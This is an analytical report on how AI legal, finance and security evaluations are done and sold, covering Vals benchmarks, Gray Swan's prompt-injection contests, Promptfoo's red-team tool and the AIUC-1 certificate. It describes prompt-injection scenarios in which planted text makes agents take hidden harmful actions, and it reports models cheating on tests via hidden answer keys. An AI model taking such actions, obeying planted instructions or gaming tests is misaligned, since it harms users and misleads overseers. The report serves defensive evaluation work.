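A wrong answer can lose a client's case or expose a law firm to a compensation claim or court penalty. Vals's October report cites more than 370 known instances worldwide of lawyers and others submitting court documents with AI errors, such as invented cases. A news item on the site that published *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reported that in May 2025 a federal judge was considering sanctions against the law firm Butler Snow over citations that ChatGPT had made up. The October study didn't cover research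 for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals, acknowledged to Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the biggest problems in that area.

Like an insurer, a law firm needs to know how often a tool fails and how much harm each failure does. An average score is only a rough guide to how often it fails. In the October study, each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy. Suppose one tool gets three points on 160 of 200 questions and zero on the other 40, while another gets three points on 80 and two on the other 120. Both score 80%, even though the first tool answered 40 questions wrongly or not at all and the second had no such failures.

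The lawyers in the study received fewer scores of zero than the AI products, although the lawyers' average score was lower. A firm that mainly fears a disastrous mistake might reasonably care more about the zeros than the average.

The marking scheme also hides some differences that matter to a lawyer. A tool gets zero for accuracy whether it gives no answer or a confident wrong one, although giving no answer is much safer. An otherwise perfect answer that includes an invented case alongside real ones could still earn one of the three points for authoritativeness. Its total would be 50 + 13.3 + 10, or about 73%, above the human lawyers' average. If a lawyer copied that answer into a court filing, the invented case would matter far more than the rest of the answer.

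Other hazards don't appear in accuracy scores. A legal tool might leak one client's files to another, or be vulnerable to prompt injection through an opponent's documents. An agent might also reach the right answer through an illegitimate shortcut, such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety of how often models take such shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Google's Gemini 75%, though models from both families are near the top of the finance ranking.

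Even as a measure of competence, a score depends heavily on the length and difficulty of the tasks. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that gives models up to eight hours for each assignment. One assignment requires models to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files from a mock private equity deal. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored 0% on the finance and legal tasks. A score near 70% on Finance Agent therefore does not show that a model can handle a whole deal.

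Vals's November study of legal help comes closer to evaluating risk because it sets a minimum standard. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that Vals and NextLadder tested 23 models on problems people might take to a legal aid office in six American states. GPT-5 simulated the person seeking help, and an automated judge scored the conversations against criteria from legal-aid experts. Vals decided that a dependable first contact should meet at least 80% of the criteria, and none of the models did. Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest at 76.37%, but its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error.

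The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing someone to a particular local service. Most offered national directories, which leave users to work out who covers their area. For a tenant with a week to respond to an eviction notice, that could be the most harmful failure in the test, yet the overall score would barely show it. A legal aid office could use the breakdown to justify letting a chatbot explain the law while staff handle referrals.

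## Gray Swan and security testing for labs and businesses

Security-testing firms sell a service in which they deliberately try to make AI tools misbehave, which Vals's legal and financial tests do not do. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2023 by Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, sells this service to both frontier labs and ordinary businesses.

Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. The funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), gives the company's own figures of over 20 customers among labs and large businesses and 11 recent system cards citing its work. (A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's risks and safeguards.) *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, from Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition, puts the company's value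 at $200 million and names six AI developers as customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the company's total includes those six, perhaps only 15 or so are ordinary businesses. A citation in a system card shows only that the developer used Gray Swan's work, and the model may have done badly.

### From competitions to products

Gray Swan's business starts with Arena, a website where people compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. Some use jailbreaks, which talk a model into producing something its developer forbids. Others use prompt injection, which plants instructions in material the model will read. Forbes BiH interviewed a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard who entered more than 1,000 challenges in about a year and earned $10,000. Arena had 15,000 competitors in May and now has over 23,000, according to Gray Swan's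 *Research-First AI Security*.

Gray Swan trains two products, Shade and Cygnal, on the attacks they invent in the Arena. Shade is an automated red teamer, a language model that attacks a customer's system. Customers can run it again whenever they change their software. Cygnal is a filter for systems already in use. It reads an AI agent's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack or breaks the customer's rules.

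Businesses can buy Cygnal through software they already use. Snowflake, a data company that invested in Gray Swan, has built Cygnal into its AI products. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists similar arrangements with Bifrost and TrueFoundry, which make software that manages a company's traffic to AI models.

### Attack success rates and repeated tries

Security testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. If 20 of 1,000 attempts get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's details, the rate is 2%.

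Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at the 35th try.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% |

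An attack success rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many attempts it covers. Two testers could examine the same system and correctly report 0.5% and 39% if the first measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the second measures the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

Real tries are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to work. But some tasks may be almost impossible to subvert, and on those the hundredth try is no more likely to work than the first.

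### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan ran a public contest for attacking AI agents, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. In late 2025, it held another contest devoted to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the later contest.

Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read, and had to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action without its user finding out. In one scenario, the participant had to write text in a marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the action,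 and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it.

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants could not target one company. The prizes totaled $40,000, less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks. Staff and computing added to the cost, but this is still a cheap way to collect training data for Shade and Cygnal.

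Every model failed against some attacks. About 3.2% of attacks succeeded overall, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these numbers are a poor guide for a business choosing a model today. Models that scored higher on a benchmark of hard science questions were slightly more resistant to attack, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Resistance seemed to depend more on which company had trained the model.

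For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But the successes clustered in certain scenarios. About 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, a rate of 0.5%, and they broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the scenarios and every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would probably have broken it in about 30. A business whose use of an agent resembles one of those 13 scenarios faces a higher risk than the 0.5% average, and the other 24 look safer.

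Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. They argue that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates are averages over beginners and experts, and an expert criminal might beat the average even with less information.

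The UK AI Security Institute and several labs sponsored the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well, but favouritism would have been difficult because participants did not know which model they were attacking and code did much of the scoring. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, and one of its models was among the easiest to attack when Gray Swan later reran a selection of the successful attacks.

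### Why two testers' rates rarely match

The overall attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition depends on whether attempts that weren't submitted for judging are counted. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gave a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 formal submissions would have given 12.8%.

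The definition of a successful attack matters as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply did not meet the other criteria for success, such as hiding what it had done. A tester who counted every harmful action would have reported a rate almost twice as high. That would be the better measure for a bank, because a customer whose money goes to a stranger loses it whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

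Test results also depend on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan's later rerun used 2,679 attacks that had each worked at least once. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at a rate of 2.5%, five times the model's rate in the competition. The highest rate was 53%, for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a testing firm has only easy attacks, a strong model will get an excellent score, and the customer won't be able to tell from the score that a better attacker would have got through.

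Different firms also usually test different tasks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents that models use to prepare compliance paperwork. Average attack success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small Qwen model. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% in Gray Swan's competition, but this roughly tenfold difference between the two Claude models may come entirely from the tests. The 10.7% figure also combines attacks with very different success rates. Four kinds of attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often.

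Comparisons can also go wrong within a single test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection in November, includes results from Gray Swan's tests. Reflection used Shade to attack 85 recorded agent sessions, and it warns readers to be careful comparing Beam with other models because the attacker was trained against Claude models. Such an attacker may be better at breaking Claude than at breaking Beam, which would make Beam look safer than it is. The effect may be small, since attacks that work on a strong model often work on others. Reflection deserves some credit for the warning, because the bias probably favours Beam.

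Beam is also a target in a three-week Gray Swan prompt injection contest, which Reflection and other labs sponsor. This is probably the contest with $300,000 in prizes that Gray Swan announced in October. According to the report, Gray Swan had run its prompt injection competition six times by then, with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What a lab asks and what a business asks

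A lab about to release a model wants to know how well it resists attacks compared with earlier models. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers to compare successive versions of a model, different safeguard settings and rival companies' models. The tasks can be invented, as long as every model gets the same ones. The lab needs many attempts because the differences are small. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against the old model and 0.5% against the new one, 1,000 attempts on each would produce about ten successes and five, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 12,000 attempts on each, the numbers would be about 120 and 60, which is convincing.

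Improvement over time is hard to measure. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models so that the lab could make them more robust. If the next model resists those attacks, the lab may have fixed the underlying weakness or merely taught the model to recognise those examples. Vals tries to avoid this problem by keeping its questions private. Gray Swan writes new scenarios for each competition, which helps but makes the rates from different competitions impossible to compare. To measure improvement, the lab would have to test the old and new models against the same fresh attacks.

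Gray Swan also promises developers transcripts, severity ratings and methods that they can cite in their safety reports. The developer still writes the report and decides which results to include and what to compare them with.

A business, by contrast, wants to know whether anyone can make its own agent, with its data and tools, break its rules. Suppose the bank has turned its chatbot into an agent that reads customers' messages, changes their addresses and refunds fees. One rule might be that the agent never refunds more than £50 without involving a member of staff. No lab would have tested whether the agent follows that rule, and whether the model would write convincing disinformation hardly matters to the bank. On its website, Gray Swan promises businesses scans that fit their own agent's tools, data and workflows.

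The lab's rate can help the bank choose a model if the test resembled the bank's use. In the 2025 competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16.2% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen, but 8.9% when it called software tools directly. The bank can then roughly estimate its own risk. If the agent reads 5,000 messages a day, one in 1,000 contains an attack and 0.5% of attacks work, the bank should expect about one successful attack every 40 days. Successful attacks would be more frequent if an attacker noticed a weakness and kept trying.

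The bank can also limit the damage from attacks in ways that the lab can't. If it programs the payment system to reject any refund above £50 that lacks staff approval, an attacker who fools the model still can't get more than £50 at a time. The attack success rate might not change, but the bank would have removed most of the danger. A tester who reports only the rate would miss this, so the bank should ask how much money each successful attack could have cost it.

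In a January 2026 announcement from Gray Swan, Kolter said businesses ask him how to get value from AI while maintaining the security that boards and customers demand. A chief executive who asks this wants assurance that it is safe to go ahead, rather than the list of faults an engineer would want.

Finding faults does less harm to Gray Swan's business than to most evaluators', because a client that hires professional attackers expects them to break something and would doubt their skill if they found nothing. But Gray Swan relies on the labs for credibility as well as fees. The investors quoted in its announcement treat its place in system cards as the reason businesses should trust it, so if a lab dropped Gray Swan, the company would lose both income and its best advertisement. This probably puts more pressure on what Gray Swan says publicly about customers than on what it finds. Its public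 record there is fairly good. Its competition paper named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most vulnerable model, and Forbes BiH lists Google DeepMind as a customer, though it may have become one after the paper came out.

### Selling both the test and the remedy

Gray Swan sells both Shade and Cygnal, so it gains when Shade finds problems that Cygnal can block. It might exaggerate how serious those problems are, or recommend the Cygnal filter where a cheaper fix would do. For the bank, the cheaper fix is the £50 limit in the payment system, which earns Gray Swan nothing.

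Even if everyone at the firm were scrupulous, Shade and Cygnal would be likely to have the same blind spots, because they learn from the same attacks. Suppose Shade breaks the bank's agent 60 times in 1,000 attempts without the Cygnal filter and three times with it. The filter would seem to stop 95% of successful attacks. But a criminal who had never used Arena might have methods that neither product has seen, and the filter might stop only half of those. The bank would learn this from an incident or from a tester with different attacks.

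The same difficulty arises with labs, because Gray Swan also sells developers of open-weight models both safety training that changes the model itself and the benchmarks that would show whether the training worked.

The main reply is that one company should handle both attack and defence. How well a filter works depends on which attacks its makers know about, and a company that watches thousands of people attack AI systems learns about new ones early. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The agency concludes that companies should keep monitoring their AI systems and updating their defences. A customer who gets a list of faults from one supplier and waits six months for a filter from another is exposed in the meantime.

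This is a good argument for passing attack data to the defenders quickly, but it doesn't show that the company selling the filter should also grade it. The customer can buy both products from Gray Swan and hire another firm to attack the protected system, which need not be expensive for a single agent. Gray Swan could also set aside some Arena attacks, keep them out of Cygnal's training, and publish how many the filter stops. The customer should also ask how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, just as Changi Airport tested its chatbot for needless refusals. Gray Swan claims in its funding announcement that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products but gives no measurements.

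Gray Swan is not unusual in selling both red teaming and protection for systems in use. MSSP Alert's *Mindgard raises $30M as enterprises look to secure AI systems* describes Mindgard, a competitor in Boston and London that also offers both and sells to banks, drug companies and hospitals. Some testing firms now have larger owners with interests of their own. OpenAI, for example, bought Promptfoo.

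### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter is Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, and Kolter also chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and OpenAI disclosed at the time that he was chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he told a reporter that month (The Bradford Era, 2024). The post became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The agreement names Kolter as the committee's chair and bars the chair from the board of OpenAI's commercial company, though he may attend its meetings. It allows the committee to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds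 would permit it.

Kolter still held the post in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher who advises the US government on AI testing, would join Kolter's committee.

Kolter's two jobs could conflict in several ways. When the committee decides whether a model is safe to release, its evidence may include Gray Swan's tests, and Kolter would be assessing his own firm's work. If the committee requires better safeguards, OpenAI might buy them from Gray Swan, and Kolter would probably benefit, since a co-founder usually owns a good part of a young company. Gray Swan might also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about OpenAI, or rival labs might at least suspect it of doing so. Those labs give Gray Swan access to their models and have to trust that nothing confidential reaches OpenAI. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened.

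Kolter's defenders can point out that few people know as much about how AI safeguards fail, and that someone with no ties to the industry would probably know much less. In a Fortune (2025) interview, a critic of OpenAI called Kolter a good choice for the job but warned that the company's commitments could turn out to be only words. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Delays cost OpenAI money, so this is some evidence that he is willing to annoy a customer, although nobody has made public which models were involved or why.

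OpenAI's critics seem fairly relaxed about Kolter's position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, lists six of the foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Kolter is not on the list, even though his firm sells to OpenAI. The campaign may consider a supplier's interest less serious than a large customer's, or may have been looking mainly at people who sit on both boards. It worries more that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. If so, the committee must depend heavily on evidence from others, which makes the independence of outside testers more important.

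Outsiders can't find out when Kolter has to recuse himself. The agreement with California requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict of interest policies but includes no recusal rule for him. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy. He may well recuse himself whenever Gray Swan comes up, but neither Gray Swan's other customers nor the public can check. The announcement about Christiano does say that, in his government work, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

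OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a short rule that Kolter takes no part in decisions about buying from Gray Swan, and that another member leads when the committee weighs Gray Swan's results. Having another member lead is easier now that Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the government, can judge the technical evidence. OpenAI already accepts the principle for outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its rules for the four organisations, none of them Gray Swan, whose assessors now work inside the company.

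## Promptfoo and its purchase by OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI, which also hires outside testers such as Gray Swan, agreed to buy Promptfoo, a San Francisco company that makes software for testing AI applications. Promptfoo's users run the software themselves, often for free, so they can look for faults in an application without showing it to an outside evaluator.

### From a spare-time project to a sale

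Ian Webster led the team building language-model products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that existing security tools could not catch a chatbot that promised a user something it had no authority to give. Webster wrote a tool that could, working nights and weekends, and published the code as open source for anyone to read and reuse. In 2024, he and Michael D'Angelo, a former engineering executive at an identity verification firm, founded a company around the tool.

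Some people used the tool to test accuracy rather than security. Willison (2025) describes how Dave Guarino used it to check models' answers about food stamps, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. All applicants in Texas face a limit on their assets, while most in California do not, so the same answer can be right in one state and wrong in the other.

Promptfoo raised a total of $23.4 million, according to Arghire's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform*. Most of it came from a July 2025 round led by Insight Partners. Andreessen Horowitz, which later invested in Vals, also took part. The round valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price OpenAI paid.

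Promptfoo had 23 employees. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its software and 130,000 used it each month. They also claimed that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, used it. Eight months earlier, Arghire had reported nearly 30 Fortune 500 companies. Some of the increase is probably real, but a single engineer trying the free version may be enough to add a company to the count.

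The free version covers 10,000 test messages a month, according to Sacra. Large customers pay for more messages and for features such as shared dashboards, access controls and compliance reports.

OpenAI (2026) announced plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for large companies to build and run AI agents. Frontier's customers would get automated tests for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools, and records of their tests. OpenAI also promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version.

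### Testing a shop's chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about orders. It must not promise a refund after the 30-day return period unless the customer has an exception code from a manager. Promptfoo's *Policy Plugin* uses a very similar rule as an example.

The shop first describes the chatbot to the software, including who uses it and what it should be able to see and do. A fuller description produces more realistic tests. The shop then connects the software to the chatbot and chooses which risks to test. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the categories, which range from leaking personal data to recommending a competitor. The shop also adds its own rules, such as the one on refunds.

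Next, a language model writes messages designed to make the chatbot break each rule. For the refund rule, it might play a customer who bought a coat 45 days ago, claims that someone on the phone already agreed to a refund, and needs the money today. The software can also apply a known jailbreak technique to a message.

The software sends the messages to the chatbot, and a language model judges the replies. "I can't refund this, but a manager may be able to help" would pass, while "I've approved your refund" would fail. Promptfoo's *Architecture* explains that when an attack fails, the software can write a follow-up based on what happened, and continue until an attack works or it reaches a set limit. The shop gets a report that sorts the chatbot's failures by type and severity, shows the conversations and suggests fixes.

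The shop saves the set-up in a file and repeats the tests before every release. If a new version of the chatbot starts promising refunds, the shop can hold it back.

Promptfoo counts a refusal or an irrelevant reply as a pass unless the rule requires an answer, so a chatbot that answered every question about refunds with the shop's opening hours would pass every test of the rule. Like Changi Airport, the shop also needs to test for needless refusals, using ordinary questions whose correct answer is yes.

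Fixed rules can score some of these. For example, the shop could require any answer about the return period to contain "30 days". In *Testing AI prompts and comparing models with promptfoo*, Deschryver recommends starting with such rules because they always give the same result for the same reply and are easy to debug.

By default, the software writes only five tests for each category. If the chatbot broke the refund rule in 10% of conversations like these, it would still pass all five tests about 59% of the time. With 50 tests, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

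Results also vary because a language model may write different attacks each time. The developer's guide idvorkin-ai-tools warns of this and adds that the standard categories can miss flaws specific to one company's agent. To compare two releases fairly, the shop should send both the same new test messages, as a lab should when it compares two models.

### Marking your own work

Testing this way is cheap and quick. Writing a set of tests usually takes about five minutes, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*, whereas Resaro spent about 120 hours testing Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant. A shop with 20 rules and 50 single-message tests for each could run them all ten times a month within the free allowance, paying only for the language models. An outside evaluator's report would soon be out of date if the shop changed its chatbot every week.

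But the shop chooses which rules to test, what counts as a failure and who sees the results. Promptfoo lets users write grading instructions that override the normal criteria. This is useful because the shop knows better than a general-purpose judge whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" amounts to promising a refund. A team with a deadline could also use these instructions to decide every doubtful case in its own favour.

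Teams may also be tempted to rerun failed tests until they pass. Suppose the shop blocks any release that fails one of 50 tests, and the chatbot breaks the rule 2% of the time. A release would pass about 36% of the time. If the team can rerun all 50 tests up to twice after a failure, the release would pass about 74% of the time without any improvement to the chatbot.

None of this matters much to a company that only wants to find faults, and *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) even presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. But a vendor that wants to convince a customer, or a deployer that wants to convince an insurer, will usually need an outside check.

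An outside evaluator could check the company's testing instead of starting from scratch. The saved file shows which rules the company tested and how it graded the replies, so the evaluator could rerun those tests and add its own. BABL does something similar in its bias audits. The evaluator would need records of every run, or it might see only one that passed by chance after earlier failures.

### A model developer that owns the test

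Many businesses use Promptfoo to choose between models. They ask models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions, then compare the answers and costs. OpenAI now owns software that could show its customers that a competitor's model is better or cheaper. Sacra warns that companies using several developers' models may see Promptfoo as biased and choose another supplier, even if it still tests every model equally well.

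A comparison could be biased unintentionally. According to Promptfoo's documentation, an OpenAI model writes the attacks by default, and like Gray Swan's Shade, it may be better at breaking some families of models than others. It isn't clear which developer this would favour. A model used as a judge may also give higher scores to answers from its own family, as PwC's Leigh Bates warned in Singapore. Users can replace both the attacker and the judge, and a business making an expensive choice should have judges from two developers score the same answers. If each judge scores a different model higher, the test has not shown which model is better.

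OpenAI could also favour its own models by supporting them first, or by taking longer to fix faults in the connections to other companies' models. This would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary backlog.

Confidentiality is a separate concern. Promptfoo advertises that ordinary evaluations run entirely on the user's computer. For red teaming, however, the software requests attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service based on the user's set-up, according to its documentation. A company that runs its agent on Claude could therefore be sending a description of that agent to a service that OpenAI owns. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has misused such information, but a company with a confidential product should find out what data leaves its systems and what OpenAI may do with it.

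The main reply to these worries is that the code remains open under the MIT licence, so anyone may read, change and redistribute it. If OpenAI altered the scoring to help its own models, users could find the change, and a competitor could develop an earlier version separately. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be fair, because a comparison tool that works properly with only one company's models would lose many users.

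This is good protection against tampering with the published code. It helps less with attacks that come from the cloud service, because users can't inspect what runs there. A separate version would also need people to maintain it as new kinds of attack appear. OpenAI's promise to continue the open-source project has no end date, but the announcement gives users no way to enforce it.

### What has happened since March

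The sale appears to have closed quickly. OpenAI announced it on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions, and Promptfoo stated in a notice dated 16 March that it "has joined OpenAI". The project's page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

The MIT licence has not changed. In *Promptfoo*, a review updated in November, Cankurt reports that the tool has also kept adding models from OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but calls the future of the open-source project unclear. That seems fair for the long term, but OpenAI has kept its promise so far.

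The project depends heavily on its founders. According to June 2026 figures from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, two accounts, apparently Webster's and D'Angelo's, made about 62% of all changes to the code, or about three-quarters if automated accounts are excluded. Nearly 300 contributors have made changes, so outsiders could probably keep a separate version going, but they would have to replace the two people who know the code best. The name of a newer account, mldangelo-oai, suggests that D'Angelo now works on the project as an OpenAI employee.

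It is unclear whether any customers left because of the sale. The software had about 416,000 downloads from its main distribution site in a month around June. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems may install the software again each time they run a test. They also don't show whether the large paying companies, which have the most reason to worry about neutrality, have left.

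On 3 June, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its service for testing applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that Evals could also test other developers' models, so OpenAI had allowed such comparisons before it owned Promptfoo. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) described Promptfoo as an external tool, so some people seem not to know about the change of ownership.

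OpenAI also offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo to those who want an open-source tool, but does not state whether the managed service uses the same technology. The service's terms prohibit customers from looking for vulnerabilities in third parties' code without OpenAI's written permission, which could make the service awkward for outside evaluators.

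### Why testing firms sell themselves

Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, security companies had already bought several firms that tested AI systems and often also provided filters to protect them. OpenAI was unusual among these buyers only in being a model developer.

| Testing firm | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Year announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Networking and security | 2024 |
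| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud security | 2025 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Protecting computers and cloud systems | 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | Network security | 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Managing and protecting web traffic | 2025 |
| SplxAI | Zscaler | Cloud security | 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models | 2026 |

Evaluation firms also buy each other's technology. In October 2026, TrustScale (2026) announced that it had bought that of RagMetrics, which sold automated judging of AI output. TrustScale sells AI training and error correction as well as evaluation.

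Investors are part of the reason. A venture capital fund usually has to return money to its backers within about ten years, so it needs each company to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. A testing firm with 23 employees is far too small to list. It could stay independent and pay its owners from its profits, as many accounting firms do, but that is rarely enough for a venture fund, which needs a few very large gains to make up for the investments that fail.

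A large software company can often afford to pay more for a testing firm than the firm is worth on its own. Suppose the firm sells $5 million of testing a year. If adding its software to a platform with $2 billion in annual sales raised those sales by 1%, the platform's owner would gain $20 million a year in sales, so the firm would be worth buying even if the owner gave the testing away.

Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who argues that businesses want testing in place before an agent touches their live systems. Ashley thinks a platform without it will sell more slowly and must either buy the capability or lose deals.

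This is convenient for many businesses. A company that already buys security products from Cisco can add AI testing without vetting a new supplier, and some companies will test their chatbots only because the tool came with another product. A combined product can also speed up repairs. Promptfoo's paid software, for example, turns a weakness it has found into a rule that blocks similar attacks.

A business that builds an agent on Frontier may get the model, the test, the filter and the report from OpenAI, and so lose a second opinion. The risk of shared blind spots is then even greater than with Gray Swan's two products. When a platform includes basic tests, managers may also decide they don't need an outside evaluator, and independent firms will find it harder to charge for those tests.

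Sacra suggests Protect AI and SplxAI as alternatives for customers who worry about OpenAI's influence. Both now belong to security companies, which have less reason than OpenAI to favour one developer's model, though they gain when a test leads a customer to buy a filter.

A large company may also drop a feature when its plans change, as OpenAI did with Evals. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave users just under six months' notice of the shutdown, scheduled for 30 November. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, cboisen reported trying to move to Promptfoo but not finding the export button mentioned in the official guide. In the guide, OpenAI (2026) now explains how to rebuild the tests by hand and warns users to check any rebuilt judge before relying on it.

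Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* of a worse danger, that a company's release system might approve a new version when the test never ran. Businesses can make it easier to switch to another testing tool by keeping their test questions, scoring rules and past results in their own files. They should also make sure that a missing result blocks a release, just as a failed test does.

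## The AIUC-1 certificate and insurance for AI agents

A vendor that has tested its own AI agent still has to convince customers to trust the results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers vendors a certificate for their agents, called AIUC-1, and insurance for certified agents. The insurance could make the certificate more trustworthy, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes will lose money if the test was too easy.

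According to Fortune (2025), AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, one of Anthropic's first employees, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates frontier models. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the company's total funding at about €47 million. AIUC also helps fund the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier labs.

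### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 51 requirements in six areas. The last column of the table shows how many require an outsider to test the agent at least every three months.

| Area | Requirements | Example | Outside tests |
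|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data separate | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts at prompt injection | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Block topics outside the agent's job | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each kind of change | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | 0 |

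The six outside tests cover hostile prompts, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks specific to the agent, hallucinations and unauthorised use of tools. For the other 45 requirements, an auditor mostly looks at evidence such as policies, settings and records. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to do these audits, says the auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The six tests may also expose faults in other areas. For example, if a hostile prompt gets the agent to reveal a customer's address, a privacy control has failed.

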